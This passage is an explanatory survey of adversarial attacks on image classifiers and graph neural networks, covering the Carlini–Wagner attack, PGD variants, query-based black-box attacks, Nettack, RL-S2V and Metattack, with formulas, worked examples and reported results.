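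The second ingredient keeps the pixels valid. Clipping after every step upsets optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the clipped point is not the one the optimiser had computed. Clipping inside the objective has another fault: once a pixel has gone far past 1, small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero and it gets stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

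xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. This let them use Adam, a fast general-purpose optimiser that has no way to handle limits on its variables. It did not produce closer adversarial examples than projection, however. With their best loss and randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with projection.

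The third ingredient is the search for c, which sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, and values above 1 always succeeded but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to look for the smallest c that works. When they compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 optimiser steps, or 200,000 gradients for one image, although Adam usually got close to its final answer within 1,000 steps.

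The ℓ∞ version needed a further change because the gradient of ‖δ‖∞ affects only the largest entry of δ. Reducing that entry can let another become the largest, so the search oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold τ and lowered τ by a tenth whenever all entries were below it. On Inception v3, a classifier of ordinary photographs, the attack reached randomly chosen target classes for every image, and the largest change in each image averaged 0.006. FGSM succeeded on 2% of images. An iterated version of FGSM succeeded on 99% with changes of about 0.01, so most of the advantage over FGSM came from taking more than one step.

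### How a saturated softmax starves the gradient

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, often 100, before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same size, also at temperature T, using the first network's probabilities for the training images as labels. The second network learns to produce logits large enough to compensate for the division by 100. In use, it runs without the division, so the softmax receives very large logits. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

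Large logits saturate the softmax, making one probability almost exactly 1 and the rest almost exactly 0. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is pᵢ for each wrong class i and pᵧ − 1 for the correct class y. With two classes and a lead of 5 for the correct one, the wrong class has a probability of 0.0067, so the gradient entries are 0.0067 and −0.0067. If distillation multiplies the lead by 100, the probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records zero. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign works as well with a tiny gradient as with a large one, but the sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged.

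A margin computed from logits avoids this problem because its gradient with respect to the two logits is 1 and −1, however confident the network is. On distilled networks, the Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded on every image under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and distillation temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found. Distillation had disabled the older attacks without removing the adversarial examples. It did raise the average ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 still amounts to an average change of less than three of the 255 brightness steps per colour value.

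Dividing the logits by T restores the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner say this is enough to make L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used, work again. FGSM still fails after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Cross-entropy or margin?

Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that the choice between logits and probabilities matters more than the use of cross-entropy, which they call the worst of their seven losses. In targeted attacks on MNIST with randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy succeeded on every image, with changes about 25% larger than those the logit margin needed. The same margin computed from probabilities succeeded on only 44%. Probabilities barely change near the original image but change sharply near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole search. For one loss built on probabilities, the average c that worked was a million.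 Logits change almost linearly between the image and the boundary, which allows a single c to work throughout.

When the softmax is not saturated, neither cross-entropy nor the margin loss is always better. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with both on their CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy fell to 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy and to 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin loss.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines individual images on which PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack disagree. In one case at a budget of 8/255, PGD reached a cross-entropy of 1.196 but left the correct class ahead by 30% to 20%. The Carlini–Wagner attack put a wrong class ahead by 57% to 35%, with a cross-entropy of only 1.057. Robey and colleagues had argued that such cases can occur. On each of three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist PGD, between 190 and 202 test images withstood PGD but not the Carlini–Wagner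 attack, and PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy on those images.

These images count against the second part of Mądry and colleagues' conjecture but not the first. PGD found the higher loss, as they predicted, but another attack that used only gradients found the error. The gap is around 2% of the images for these networks and larger for some others. Liu and colleagues tested a network trained with a different method, MART, and measured a success rate of 48.5% for PGD and 53.7% for the Carlini–Wagner attack under the same ℓ∞ budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, PGD did better on a MART-trained network, succeeding 60.4% of the time compared with 48.6% for Carlini–Wagner.

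### DeepFool and attacks on a few pixels

DeepFool reaches a nearby boundary with much less computation. It treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. For a two-class linear score s with weights w, that step is −s·w/‖w‖₂². With w = (3, 4) and a score of 1, the step is (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2 and brings the score to zero. DeepFool is untargeted, since it moves towards whichever boundary is closest under this approximation. Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own attack, which they aimed at the easiest target for each image. On MNIST the average distance was 2.11 for DeepFool and 1.36 for their attack, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.85 and 0.17.

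An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels can change, and a count has no useful gradient. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) therefore chooses pixels greedily. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate how much changing each pair of pixels would raise the target class's score and lower the others, then sets the best pair to an extreme value. Scoring every pair is impractical on large images, where Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step takes 2³⁶ operations.

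Their own ℓ0 attack works in the other direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the ℓ2 attack, fixes the pixel that contributed least to the result at its original value, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack fails. For randomly chosen targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. The changes are easy to see because an ℓ0 budget doesn't limit how much each pixel may change.

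### Faster and stronger attacks since 2025

PGD spends most of its computation on images for which it never fools the model. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, noticed that it often enters a loop on such images. For example, if the gradient for the pixel in the earlier table turns negative at 0.53, the pixel moves to 0.51, and if the gradient turns positive there, the pixel moves back to 0.53. Once the whole image matches the image from an earlier step, the same sequence of gradients must repeat, because the step size is fixed and nothing else carries over between steps. The attack can then stop without missing any perturbation it would have found by continuing.

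Doldo and colleagues tested this early stopping on twelve robust models with a limit of 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy was the same with and without it. The number of steps fell by 42% to 96% on ten of the models and by less than 2% on the other two, where loops were rare. On one large ImageNet model, the number of steps fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps.

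Auto-PGD, a 2020 variant, avoids loops by adding momentum and adjusting its own step size. Researchers disagree on whether this makes it stronger. Doldo and colleagues found that plain PGD reduced accuracy more than Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models, by 7 to 11 percentage points on four of them. Liu and colleagues found that Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more in all 24 of their ℓ∞ comparisons at 8/255, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The two groups tested different models, and Doldo and colleagues did no tuning, so which attack is stronger seems to depend on the model and the settings. Running both is safer, since an image is robust only if every attack fails on it.

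Liu and colleagues also proposed a new attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), to deal with high-loss perturbations that cause no error. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. In later stages it lowers the second most likely class, then the third and so on, so that their probability can shift to one wrong class. On four versions of a CIFAR-10 network, each trained with a different defence, its average success rate at 8/255 was 54.3%, which is 5.0 points above PGD and 4.2 above Auto-PGD. It was only 1.8 points above the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose margin loss already compares classes, so much of the gain over PGD may come from that comparison.

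In a preprint, Liu and colleagues compare their own method, SDM, with its rivals. Their CIFAR-10 figures put Auto-PGD slightly ahead from 16/255 upwards (92.9% against 92.6% at 16/255), although they state that SDM leads at every budget. They chose SDM's schedule of stages by experiment and note that it may need adjusting for other models.

### Attacks without gradients

The methods described so far require access to the model's weights. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, but how well it transfers depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the real model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%. Seven PGD steps on the network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Examples made on a second network trained in the same way reduced it to 64.2%, and examples made on an ordinarily trained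 copy reduced it only to 86.0%.

Adversarial examples also transfer better when the surrogate misclassifies them with higher confidence. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and raised κ, the minimum lead that the target class must have over the other classes in the surrogate's scores. The transfer rate rose steadily to nearly 100% at a κ of about 20. Transfer to a distilled network needed a κ of 40, and gave them a second way to break distillation as a defence.

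If the real model returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient. The direct way is to measure the loss with one input value raised by a small amount h, measure it again with that value lowered by h, and divide the difference by 2h. This takes two queries per value, so a single gradient of a 32 × 32 colour image takes 6,144 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take about 123,000. For a 299 × 299 photograph, one gradient takes more than half a million. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), includes zeroth-order optimisation, an attack that estimates gradients value by value in this way. It also includes simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which shifts all values at once in a random direction and then in the opposite direction. Each SPSA estimate takes two queries whatever the size of the image, but it is noisy,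 so the attacker has to average many.

Some score-based attacks use no gradient. The Square attack proposes random square-shaped changes and, as *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) describes it, keeps a change only if it reduces the loss the attacker is minimising.

If the model returns only a label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary. The search starts from any image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of another object, and moves towards the original. Halving the interval between the two images ten times locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between them. The attacker then tries small moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while the label stays wrong. With a fixed perturbation budget ε, the attack succeeds only once the distance to the original falls below ε. Lowd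 and Meek's attack on spam filters was an early search of this kind.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the real model |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A similar model and data to train it | None before the final attempt, unless the real model labels the training data |
| Gradient estimate, value by value | Scores | Two per input value for each gradient |
| Gradient estimate, random directions | Scores | Two per direction, with many directions for each gradient |
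| Random search | Scores | One per proposed change |
| Boundary search | Labels only | One per point tried |

Attacks with less information are usually weaker. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares the Square attack with three white-box attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, and the Square attack left the network with the highest accuracy of the four. It can still be useful against a model whose gradients are zero or misleading, because it doesn't compute gradients.

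## How did the first attacks on graph neural networks define a small change?

People can check an altered image by eye, but not a graph with thousands of nodes. A cap on the number of flips limits how much an attacker can change, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice. Because nodes are linked, an attacker can also change one node's predicted label by altering another node, an option that images don't offer. The attack often has to still work after the model is retrained on the altered graph.

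In *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) write the attacker's limit as Q(Ĝ, G) < ε, where Q compares the altered graph Ĝ with the original G. Q is difficult to choose, and two papers from 2018 defined it differently. Zügner and colleagues counted flips and added two tests of whether a change would be noticed in their attack, Nettack. Dai and colleagues tried to permit only changes that leave the correct label unchanged, so for node classification they let the attacker delete a single edge.

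### Nettack's budget and its two-level problem

Nettack tries to change the predicted class of one target node, v₀. The attacker controls a set of attacker nodes and can change only their features and edges. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls other nodes but not the target. In Zügner and colleagues' examples, buying followers for an account is a direct attack, and hijacking the accounts of the target's friends is an influencer attack.

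Written out, the budget on edge and feature flips is:

Σ|Xᵤᵢ − X′ᵤᵢ| + Σ|Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ

The second sum counts each pair of nodes once. With a budget of six on a citation network, an attacker could add four false citations and insert two words, or make all six changes to citations.

Within this budget, the attacker looks for the graph that most favours a wrong class after retraining:

maximise ln Z\*(v₀, c) − ln Z\*(v₀, c_old) over A′, X′ and c ≠ c_old

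subject to Z\* = f(A′, X′; θ\*) and θ\* = argmin L(θ; A′, X′) over θ

Z\*(v₀, c) is the probability that the retrained model assigns to class c for the target v₀, and c_old is the class the attacker wants to displace. The weights θ\* in the second line are those that best fit the altered graph, so computing a candidate graph's exact score requires training the model on that graph. If the weights stay fixed at their values from the original graph, the optimisation problem has only one level and describes an evasion attack.

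### The test on the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues argued that limiting the number of changes might not be enough to keep them unnoticed, especially if the attack needs a large Δ. They therefore also required the altered graph to have a degree distribution similar to the original's. In many real networks, degrees roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with d links is proportional to d^(−α). A larger α means fewer highly connected nodes.

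The test comes from Bessi (2015), in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*. It compares one power law fitted to both graphs' degrees together with separate power laws fitted to each graph. For n nodes with degrees of at least d_min, Nettack calculates

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

l = n log α + nα log d_min − (α + 1) Σ log dᵢ

Λ = 2·[l(original) + l(altered) − l(both together)]

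The log-likelihood l measures how well a power law fits the degrees. If the two graphs have the same degrees, separate power laws fit them no better than a shared one, and Λ is zero. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

This threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.95, where most statistical tests use 0.05. For two large independent samples from the same power law, Λ exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases and 0.004 in 95%. The usual cutoff of 3.84 limits false alarms, but Zügner and colleagues reasoned that an investigator looking for manipulation would worry more about missing it. Although they could not easily calculate how often the test would miss a manipulated graph, a lower cutoff reduces that risk, so they chose one that would flag 95% of unmanipulated samples. Bessi's example of two samples from the same distribution has a Λ of 0.0065 and would fail the test.

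However, the 95% is not the chance of catching an attacker, because an altered graph is a copy of the original with a few edges changed. Λ therefore starts at zero and rises slowly, whereas two independent samples differ by chance from the start.

The threshold can still restrict an attack. In a graph with 2,000 nodes of degree 2 or more and an average log degree of 1.2, adding one edge between two nodes of degree 3 gives a Λ of about 0.0002 when d_min is 2. Since Λ grows roughly with the square of the total shift, four such edges give 0.0032 and five give 0.0050, which exceeds the threshold. The attacker can add more edges by also deleting edges between nodes of degree 4, since those deletions reverse the effect on the degree distribution.

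*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that later studies compared other statistics, including how often a node's neighbours link to each other and how often they share its class. Those studies used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Bessi had avoided that test because its p-values are only approximate for whole numbers such as degrees.

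### A sign error in the published formula

Equation 7 in the conference version of Nettack has a plus sign before the last term of the log-likelihood, (α + 1) Σ log dᵢ, where it should have a minus sign. The formula comes from a probability density of α·d_min^α / d^(α+1), and the logarithm of 1/d^(α+1) is −(α + 1) log d. Bessi's paper has the same error in its logarithm, although the product on the line before is correct. Zügner and colleagues list the error on their web page and say they fixed it in the online paper and in their code in December 2021. GreatX, a separate software package, has two versions of the test, one with the minus sign and one with the plus sign.

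The date of the fix suggests that the 2018 experiments used the wrong sign. With d_min = 2, as in GreatX, the wrong sign can only make Λ larger, so the test would have been stricter than intended. In the example above, each value of Λ would be about 2.3 times as large, so the attacker could add only two edges instead of four. The error therefore doesn't seem to have made Nettack look stronger than it was.

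The corrected formula still mixes two conventions. The estimate of α is for a density proportional to d^(−α), but the log-likelihood uses d^(−(α+1)). According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), the constant that goes with d^(−α) is (α − 1)·d_min^(α−1), which would give

l = n log(α − 1) + n(α − 1) log d_min − α Σ log dᵢ

In the same example, this version raises Λ by about 13% and still allows four edges, so the mismatch matters much less than the sign.

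### The test on features

For features such as the words in a paper, Nettack checks which ones occur together. It builds a second graph whose nodes are the features, with an edge between any two that occur together somewhere in the original data. Checking only how often each word occurs would miss an obvious kind of manipulation, because adding one word to one paper hardly changes that word's overall frequency, but a reader might notice two words that don't normally appear together.

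To decide whether it may add feature i to node u, Nettack imagines choosing one of u's existing features at random and moving to a random neighbour in the co-occurrence graph. The probability of arriving at i is

p(i | Sᵤ) = (1/|Sᵤ|) Σ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ, summed over the features j in Sᵤ

where Sᵤ is the set of features u already has, Eᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have occurred together, and dⱼ is the number of features that have occurred with j. The probability must exceed half of the highest value it could take for that node.

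Suppose a paper contains "neural", "network" and "method", which have occurred with 10, 20 and 100 other words. The highest possible probability is (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.01)/3 = 0.053, and the threshold is half that, 0.027. A new word that has occurred only with "neural" has a probability of 0.033 and passes. One that has occurred with "network" and "method" has a probability of 0.020 and fails, because a match with a common word such as "method" adds little to the probability. Removing a feature always passes, since it creates no new combination.

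When Zügner and colleagues attacked papers on neural networks, Nettack inserted words such as "probabilistic" and "probability" with the constraint, and "efforts" and "david" without it. The constraint prevents crude insertions but does not ensure that the resulting text makes sense.

### A linear stand-in and a greedy search

Nettack avoids the repeated training runs by attacking a simpler surrogate. A two-layer GCN computes softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂), where Â stands for the product D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2). Without the nonlinear function σ, the two weight matrices merge into one, W, and the scores before the softmax are

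Â²XW

Here XW gives each node's scores from its own features, and the target's row of Â² gives the weight of each node within two links. Nettack trains this surrogate once on the original graph, then keeps W fixed and searches as follows:

1. List the edge and feature flips that involve an attacker node and pass both tests.
2. Calculate the target's margin under the surrogate after each flip.
3. Apply the flip that gives the lowest margin.
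4. Repeat until the budget Δ is used up.

The victim then trains on the altered graph. The attacker needs no access to the victim, but the search ignores how retraining will change the weights. The search is also greedy, so it can miss two flips that work well only in combination.

A graph of five nodes shows how the scoring works. Its edges are 1–2, 3–4 and 4–5. There are two classes, A and B, and the target, node 1, belongs to A. The score for A minus the score for B, computed from each node's own features, is 0.2 for node 1, 0.6 for node 2 and −1 for each of the others. Nodes 1 and 2 have degree 2 counting self-links, so each gets a weight of 0.5 in the target's row of Â². The target's margin is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, which is positive, so the surrogate correctly predicts A.

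Each weight in that row comes from

[Â²]₁ᵤ = (1/√(d₁dᵤ)) Σ ã₁ₖãₖᵤ/dₖ, summed over k

where ã is 1 for a link or self-link and 0 otherwise. Adding the edge 1–4 raises d₁ from 2 to 3 and d₄ from 3 to 4. The weight of node 4 becomes (1/√12)(1/3 + 1/4) = 0.168. Nodes 3 and 5 are now two links from the target and get 0.102 each, and the weights of nodes 1 and 2 fall to 0.361 and 0.340. The new margin is

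0.361 × 0.2 + 0.340 × 0.6 − 0.168 − 0.102 − 0.102 = −0.096

The surrogate now predicts B. The table compares this flip with three others, leaving aside the two tests. The last column shows the margin an attacker would expect from the gradient on the original graph.

| Flip | Kind of attack | Margin after the flip | Margin expected from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 1–2 | Direct | 0.200 | 0.400 |
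| Add 1–3 | Direct | −0.051 | −0.529 |
| Add 1–4 | Direct | −0.096 | −0.499 |
| Add 2–3 | Influencer | 0.151 | −0.025 |

The gradient ranks 1–3 above 1–4, although 1–4 does more damage. It also predicts that the influencer flip will change the label, but the label stays the same. The gradient is wrong here because adding the whole edge considerably changes the degrees in the denominators. Zügner and colleagues found real cases in which the gradient even had the wrong sign.

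Nettack can calculate exact scores quickly because flipping an edge changes only the terms that involve its two end nodes. It can therefore update each weight in constant time instead of multiplying the matrices again, and it updates Λ in the same way. Feature flips are even simpler to score because the scores are linear in X, so for a fixed wrong class, the gradient gives the exact effect of flipping a feature.

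### What Nettack achieved

Zügner and colleagues tested their attack on two citation networks (Cora-ML and Citeseer) and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links and no features. They labelled 20% of the nodes, half for training and half to decide when to stop training. They then chose 40 target nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. They repeated this for five random splits and retrained the victim ten times for each attack.

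The budget was the target's degree plus two, because nodes with many links are harder to attack. So a paper with four links could lose all four and gain two false ones. For influencer attacks, the attacker controlled five randomly chosen neighbours of the target.

The table shows the share of targets that the retrained models classified correctly. Column Network is another graph neural network. DeepWalk learns a description of each node from random walks and ignores node features, so attacks on it changed only edges. The random attack linked the target to nodes from other classes, and FGSM used the gradient to choose flips.

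| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs | Column Network, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| FGSM, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Random edges, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

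Direct attacks still worked after the model was retrained, and they transferred to models quite unlike the surrogate. On Cora-ML, FGSM did almost as much damage to the GCN as Nettack did, so exact scoring added little. Exact scoring mattered far more on PolBlogs, where FGSM was less effective than adding random edges. Influencer attacks were much weaker than direct ones. On Cora-ML they caused fewer errors than random edges, which connected directly to the target. Still, they changed the predicted class of about a quarter of the targets that the GCN had classified correctly, without altering those targets directly.

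Nodes with more links were only slightly harder to attack. Accuracy fell from 0.878 to 0.003 for targets with one to five links, and from 1.0 to 0.05 for those with a hundred or more. The second group also had budgets of more than a hundred flips, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-connected node would withstand a few changes.

In another experiment, the attacker saw only the part of Cora closest to the target, trained the surrogate on it and applied the resulting changes to the full graph. Direct attacks still worked when the attacker saw 10% of the graph. That 10% included the target's nearest neighbours, which matter most to a two-layer network. Influencer attacks needed the attacker to see 75% of the graph and make many more changes.

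### Dai and colleagues: keeping the correct label

A limit on flips doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. If an attacker replaces most of a paper's citations, the model's new prediction might be reasonable. For this reason, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, added an equivalency indicator to their definition. This function equals 1 if the altered graph has the same meaning for the classification task and 0 otherwise, and the attacker may use only graphs for which it equals 1.

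They defined the indicator in two ways. If a perfect classifier is available, it equals 1 whenever that classifier gives both graphs the same label. Otherwise, it allows only small local modifications, where E and Ẽ are the sets of edges before and after the attack:

|(E − Ẽ) ∪ (Ẽ − E)| < m, with every edge of Ẽ joining nodes at most b links apart in G

The first condition limits the number of flips, as Δ does. The second allows a new edge only between nodes that were already close to each other, a limit that Nettack's rules do not impose. Dai and colleagues give the example of a friendship network, where adding many friends at once, or someone with no friends in common, would look suspicious. In the five-node example, the second condition would forbid the edge 1–4, because no path connected the two nodes before the attack.

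Their main attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards which actions to take. It changes edges one at a time and receives a reward of 1 if the final graph fools the classifier and −1 if it does not, so it needs only the classifier's predicted labels. A second neural network, called a Q-function, learns to estimate the final reward of each possible move. RL-S2V chooses one end of each edge and then the other, so it doesn't have to score every pair of nodes. On a graph the size of Cora, this takes about 5,400 scores per edge change instead of 3.7 million. RL-S2V uses the same Q-function for all targets, so once trained, it can attack new ones without querying the classifier.

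Dai and colleagues tested the perfect-classifier definition on random graphs, where the task was to tell whether a graph had one, two or three separate components. Components are easy to count exactly, so they could reject any change that altered the true answer. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, one version of the target network was 97.5% accurate before the attack. Random changes lowered its accuracy to 82.8%, RL-S2V lowered it to 58.7%, and a genetic algorithm that used the network's confidence scores lowered it to 53.7%.

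No perfect classifier exists for real networks, so for node classification Dai and colleagues allowed the attacker to delete one edge within two links of the target node. They attacked a GCN with fixed weights on three citation networks and on Finance, a network of buyers, sellers and credit cards with 2.4 million nodes. The percentages are accuracies over all the test nodes they attacked.

| Attack | Information about the classifier | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
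|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | None | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Gradient | Weights | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | Scores | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| RL-S2V | Labels | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Exhaustive search | – | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

Because only one deletion was allowed, Dai and colleagues could try every option, so the last row gives the exact robust accuracy for this perturbation set. All three informed attacks came within 1.2 percentage points of it. On another 500 Cora nodes, which it had not trained on, RL-S2V reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0% without any queries. Exhaustive search reduced it to 70.8%, so RL-S2V found a little over half of the possible errors.

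Nettack's near-total success and the ten-point drop on Cora come from different tests. An average paper in Cora has four links, so Nettack's rule would allow six flips, which could include false citations and changed words. Its results cover selected targets after retraining. Dai and colleagues allowed only one deletion and didn't study poisoning. They reported that two edge changes would reduce accuracy to 60% or lower, but considered two deletions too many for nodes with so few links, because the correct label might change.

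Later attacks using reinforcement learning allowed more kinds of change. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes a 2020 attack by Sun and colleagues that adds new nodes, such as forged accounts, because they considered this more realistic than editing existing links. It also covers ReWatt, a 2021 method by Ma and colleagues that balances additions and removals better than RL-S2V and outperformed it in their tests.

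## How are edges chosen when the attack is on a whole graph?

Nettack uses its whole budget to attack one node. A global attack has one budget for the entire graph and tries to make the model misclassify as many nodes as possible, so the attacker has to choose which nodes to attack as well as which edges to flip. Most papers set the budget as a share of the existing edges. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so a 5% budget allows 399 flips among about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, which gives roughly 10¹⁷⁶⁶ combinations. This budget allows only one flip for every seven nodes, whereas Nettack's rule would allow about eight for a single node with an average number of edges.

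### Differentiating through training

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced the first global poisoning attack on graph neural networks, which later papers call Metattack. Unlike Nettack, Metattack takes account of how retraining changes the weights. It treats the adjacency matrix A as a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training and judges by how well the trained model performs. Training is a chain of steps

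θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L_train(θₜ, A)

and every step depends on A. The chain rule therefore gives the derivative of the loss after training with respect to each entry of A, which is called the meta-gradient.

For example, a model with one edge weight a and one learned weight w predicts aw. The correct answer is 1 and the loss is ½(aw − 1)². Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step with learning rate α = 0.5, which gives w = 0.5a. If the attacker starts from a = 1 and keeps w fixed at its trained value of 0.5, the gradient with respect to a is (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25. But changing a before training also changes the trained w. Substituting w = 0.5a turns the loss into ½(0.5a² − 1)², and its gradient at a = 1 is −0.5. Here, an attack with fixed weights misses the half of the edge's effect that comes through training.

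The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their labels. One version, Meta-Train, maximises the loss on the labelled nodes instead, because a model that fits its own training nodes badly will probably do badly elsewhere. Another, Meta-Self, trains a surrogate on the original graph and uses its predictions as stand-in labels for the other nodes. Meta-Self then works as follows:

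1. Train the surrogate from random weights for 100 steps on the current graph.
2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes, and reverse its sign for pairs that already have an edge, since the only possible change there is a removal.
3. Flip the pair with the highest score, provided that the graph still passes Nettack's degree test and no node loses its last link.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

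The surrogate is Nettack's linear GCN with the softmax restored. The table gives the error rate of an ordinary GCN trained on the altered graph. DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") is a baseline that uses every node's true label to remove random edges within classes and add random edges between classes.

| Data | Attack | No changes | 1% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
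| Cora-ML | Meta-Self | 16.6% | 17.0% | 24.5% | 34.5% |
| Cora-ML | DICE | 16.6% | 16.6% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Citeseer | Meta-Self | 28.5% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| Citeseer | DICE | 28.5% | 28.4% | 28.9% | 29.7% |
| PolBlogs | Meta-Self | 6.4% | 11.4% | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| PolBlogs | DICE | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.2% | 14.4% |

With 1% of edges changed, the attack had almost no effect on Cora-ML. With 5% changed on Citeseer, the GCN did worse than logistic regression on the node features alone, so using the edges had become worse than ignoring them. Zügner and Günnemann also ran Nettack as a global attack by aiming each edge flip at a randomly chosen node. It caused 31.9% error on Citeseer at 5% and did not finish within three days on Cora-ML.

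About 80% of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML added edges. Of all its changes, 71% linked nodes from different classes and 15% removed links between nodes of the same class. This makes sense because a GCN relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. DICE makes only these two kinds of change but does far less damage, so the choice of node pairs matters more than the kind of change. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added edges with ordinary ones by node degree, by centrality and by how far apart the two nodes had been. They found no clear difference and did not explain why the added edges are so harmful.

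The attack does harm mainly by changing the weights the model learns in training. When Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of Cora-ML's edges, a GCN trained on the original graph lost only a little accuracy on the altered one. A GCN trained on the altered graph classified only about half of the nodes correctly, even when tested on the original graph.

Simulating more training steps does not always make the attack stronger. With 10 surrogate steps instead of 100, Meta-Self caused 29.7% error on Cora-ML at a 5% budget, compared with 24.5% in the table, but it caused less error than with 100 steps on Citeseer (29.9%) and PolBlogs (17.4%). The greedy search therefore falls noticeably short of the worst possible graph on at least one of these datasets.

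### Treating flips as probabilities

Metattack never reconsiders a flip once it has made it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead adjust all possible flips together. They give each pair of nodes a value sᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no flip and 1 means a full flip. A missing edge gets the weight sᵢ and an existing edge gets 1 − sᵢ. A GCN can process fractional edges, so the attacker can use PGD, as on images, to solve

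minimise f(s) over s, subject to s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ Δ and 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1

where f is the attack loss summed over the nodes, either the negative of the cross-entropy or a margin.

A gradient step can push the total above the budget Δ, and the projection then returns the nearest permitted point. It subtracts the same number μ from every value and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, with μ chosen so that the total equals the budget. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, μ is zero. Suppose the budget is 1 and a step produces (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2), which totals 2.2. Subtracting 0.3 from each value would bring the total to 1 but make the last value negative, so the projection sets that value to zero. The other three must then lose 1 between them, so μ is 1/3 and the result is about (0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0). On a real graph, the attacker finds μ by repeatedly halving an interval.

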